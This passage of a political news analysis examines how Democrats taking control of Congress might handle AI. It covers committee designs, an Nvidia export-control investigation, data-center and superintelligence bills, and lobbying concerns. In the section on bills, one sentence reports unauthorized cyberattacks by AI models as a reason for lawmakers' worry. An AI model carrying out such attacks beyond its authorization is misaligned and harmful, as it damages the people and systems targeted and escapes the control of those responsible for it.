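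In September, before the letter, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea after the election. He had just told Fortune that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

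In a letter on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI models, address cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable. He also wanted Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement. He thought a select committee would keep a "constant spotlight on AI" and help voters trust his party. But he didn't say how many senators should serve on it, how many should be Republicans or who should choose its chair, and those details would determine whether the groups had reason to welcome it.

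Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members. He argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, so a single body should hear from a range of experts and develop legislation. The existing committees would keep their oversight work. If the joint committee could develop bills but not approve them, it would have to send them to Cantwell or another chair.

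The Center for American Progress, the think tank closest to the party's leadership, also wanted a joint committee. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argued for one mainly because of the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. The center considered this threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Congress would have to set the committee's size, leadership and powers in the measure that created it.

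| Body | Members | Who would choose the Democrats | Could it approve bills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House select committee | Representatives | Jeffries, as Speaker | Only if the House gave it that power |
| Senate select committee | Senators | Formally the steering committee and conference, with Schumer likely to have the main say | Only if the Senate gave it that power |
| Joint select committee | Both | Usually Jeffries and Schumer, each for his own chamber | Only if both chambers gave it that power, which is rare |
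| House AI caucus | Representatives who join | Nobody | No |

Jeffries could act fastest because the House can create a select committee by majority vote when it adopts its rules in January, as it did with the climate panel in 2019. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster a resolution to create one, so Schumer would probably need some Republican support. Both chambers would have to agree to a joint committee, and Republicans would expect a good share of the seats in return.

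The joint committee on deficit reduction that Congress created in 2011 shows how much those terms matter. Each of the four party leaders chose three of its 12 members. If seven members had agreed on a bill, both chambers would have had to vote on it quickly, without amendments or a filibuster. The members couldn't agree, and the committee closed without producing a bill.

An AI committee with the same rules could be dangerous for opponents of preemption. If all six Republicans favored overriding state laws, they would need only one of the six Democrats to send a bill to the floor, 7–5, and senators who opposed it couldn't filibuster it. The six Democrats Jeffries and Schumer chose would then matter more than almost any committee chair. A joint committee that could only hold hearings and write a report would carry much less risk, but it would do less to produce the safeguards the groups want.

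In 1946, Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the power to approve bills on nuclear matters for both chambers. Its members became experts, which is what supporters of an AI committee hope for. They also became strong promoters of nuclear power, and critics thought the committee was too close to the agency and industry it oversaw. Congress took away its powers in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. Dividing AI among six or more committees, as Congress does now, is slow and confusing, but it means companies have to win over more than one chair.

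More freedom for the leader helps the groups only if he shares their goals. Jeffries had a free choice for his AI commission, and he picked people whom the Revolving Door Project and its allies criticized. He could appoint the same people to a select committee, and the caucus could not vote to block them. He could also appoint a critic of the industry who has little seniority.

The incoming chairs who lobbied against a House select committee have an interest in keeping their authority, but their argument is also reasonable. Pallone's Energy and Commerce Committee already has staff who know consumer protection law, and a select committee would spend its first months hiring. If the select committee couldn't approve bills, it might mainly give members a place to talk about AI while Energy and Commerce made the decisions.

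House members have meanwhile formed a new bipartisan AI caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Such a caucus is a voluntary group of lawmakers interested in the same subject. It can't hold a markup or issue a subpoena, so leading it doesn't give a member the powers of a committee chair. Its members can still find cosponsors from the other party, which is useful for any AI bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate.

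### Investigations

The new majority's most concrete plans concern Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used to train AI. On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump pressed it to. Lawmakers were already asking whether the company had complied with export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China.

Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom he accused of abusing his power. Hendrix and Jackson collected similar statements from other Democrats. Schumer said his party would use its "full power" to investigate. Warren wanted to know which senior officials had supported Huang's return, and Garcia objected to a president taking part in the board decisions of a company he invests in.

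Andy Kim of New Jersey called for Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December, while Republicans still ran it, and acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, the Associated Press reported. Lutnick was no longer on the witness list. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to chair it in January. She could then schedule another hearing and seek a subpoena for Lutnick, which he could resist only in public.

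These promises show that both leaders are willing to confront a very large technology company, which counts against the idea that they always protect the industry. The promises are weaker evidence of where the leaders stand on AI regulation. Investigating Nvidia also means investigating the Trump administration, which Democrats would want to do anyway. Several Republicans were asking similar questions, including Senator John Curtis of Utah, who wanted to know who in the government had advised Nvidia's board. A Democrat can also attack Huang's dealings with Trump and still support a preemption bill that OpenAI or Google would like.

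The investigation could also compete with hearings on frontier AI safety for limited staff time if it leads to a long dispute over Commerce Department documents. Warren can do most of the investigation without slowing Cantwell, whose committee would probably handle a general AI law. In the House, Garcia and Lofgren both plan to investigate federal agencies and technology companies, so the chairs will have to agree on who does what.

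### Bills in preparation

Democrats' legislative plans were less definite. They argued that the rapid growth of AI demanded action, and unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models had given them new reasons to worry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Bills already in Congress covered subjects from copyright to "kill switches" for shutting down AI systems in an emergency. They will expire in January unless they pass first.

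Greg Landsman of Ohio had one of the more specific plans. Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December that he wanted to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one large bill. He sits on Energy and Commerce but isn't in line to chair it, so he'll need Pallone to schedule the bill.

Democrats may find it easiest to agree on data centers. Hickenlooper thinks data center owners should pay for their own grid upgrades, and Van Hollen promised to protect families from higher power bills. Voters strongly support restrictions. A law on electricity prices would help people, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over state AI laws or require anyone to test an AI model. Leaders could pass one and call it a strong guardrail on AI without addressing the groups' main concern.

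Bernie Sanders went much further than either candidate for leader. He declared a national emergency over AI and called on Congress to pause the development of advanced systems and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. As chair, he could hold hearings on what AI does to jobs, but he wouldn't have much control over a bill to ban superintelligence, which would fit more naturally under the Commerce Committee.

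Cantwell, who will probably have that control, has been more cautious. Before the election she joined 16 other senators in urging Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. That request, which concerned international standards for developing, testing and using the models, puts her on record as taking the risks seriously, but the groups would learn more from her draft of a domestic law.

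Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, so almost every Democrat can now endorse such guardrails without political harm.

### Warnings about access

Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, expected technology companies to approach the new majority quickly. Many had been close to the Trump administration and now needed Democratic allies. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026), she warned that skilled lobbyists would present weak rules as reasonable compromises, and that both parties had a long habit of giving in.

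Her main example was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consulting firm had harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Congress held prominent hearings where Mark Zuckerberg testified, but it never passed a general federal privacy law. Those hearings probably looked like progress at the time, which should make Democrats planning a televised investigation of Nvidia uncomfortable.

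Industry pressure doesn't explain all of that failure. California officials also opposed Pallone's 2022 privacy bill over preemption, and Democrats could fail to pass an AI law for the same reason even if every chair refuses to meet with lobbyists. But Haven is right that holding a hearing doesn't commit anyone to a vote.

At one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums in 2023, she argued that Congress should regulate AI's existing harms, partly to gain the experience it would need to prevent catastrophic ones. The roadmap that followed disappointed her. It mostly advised committees to consider various concerns. In June 2023, before the forums began, Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer to open the meetings to the public, release the materials and include people whom badly designed AI systems had harmed, but he held the meetings in private.

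Schumer has also prepared for 2027 mostly in private. His spokesperson described months of work with incoming chairs and other Democrats but didn't say which companies or advocacy groups they had consulted. Private drafting is normal, and senators often need it to reach a compromise. Schumer could still answer much of the criticism by naming the outside organizations that helped shape the agenda.
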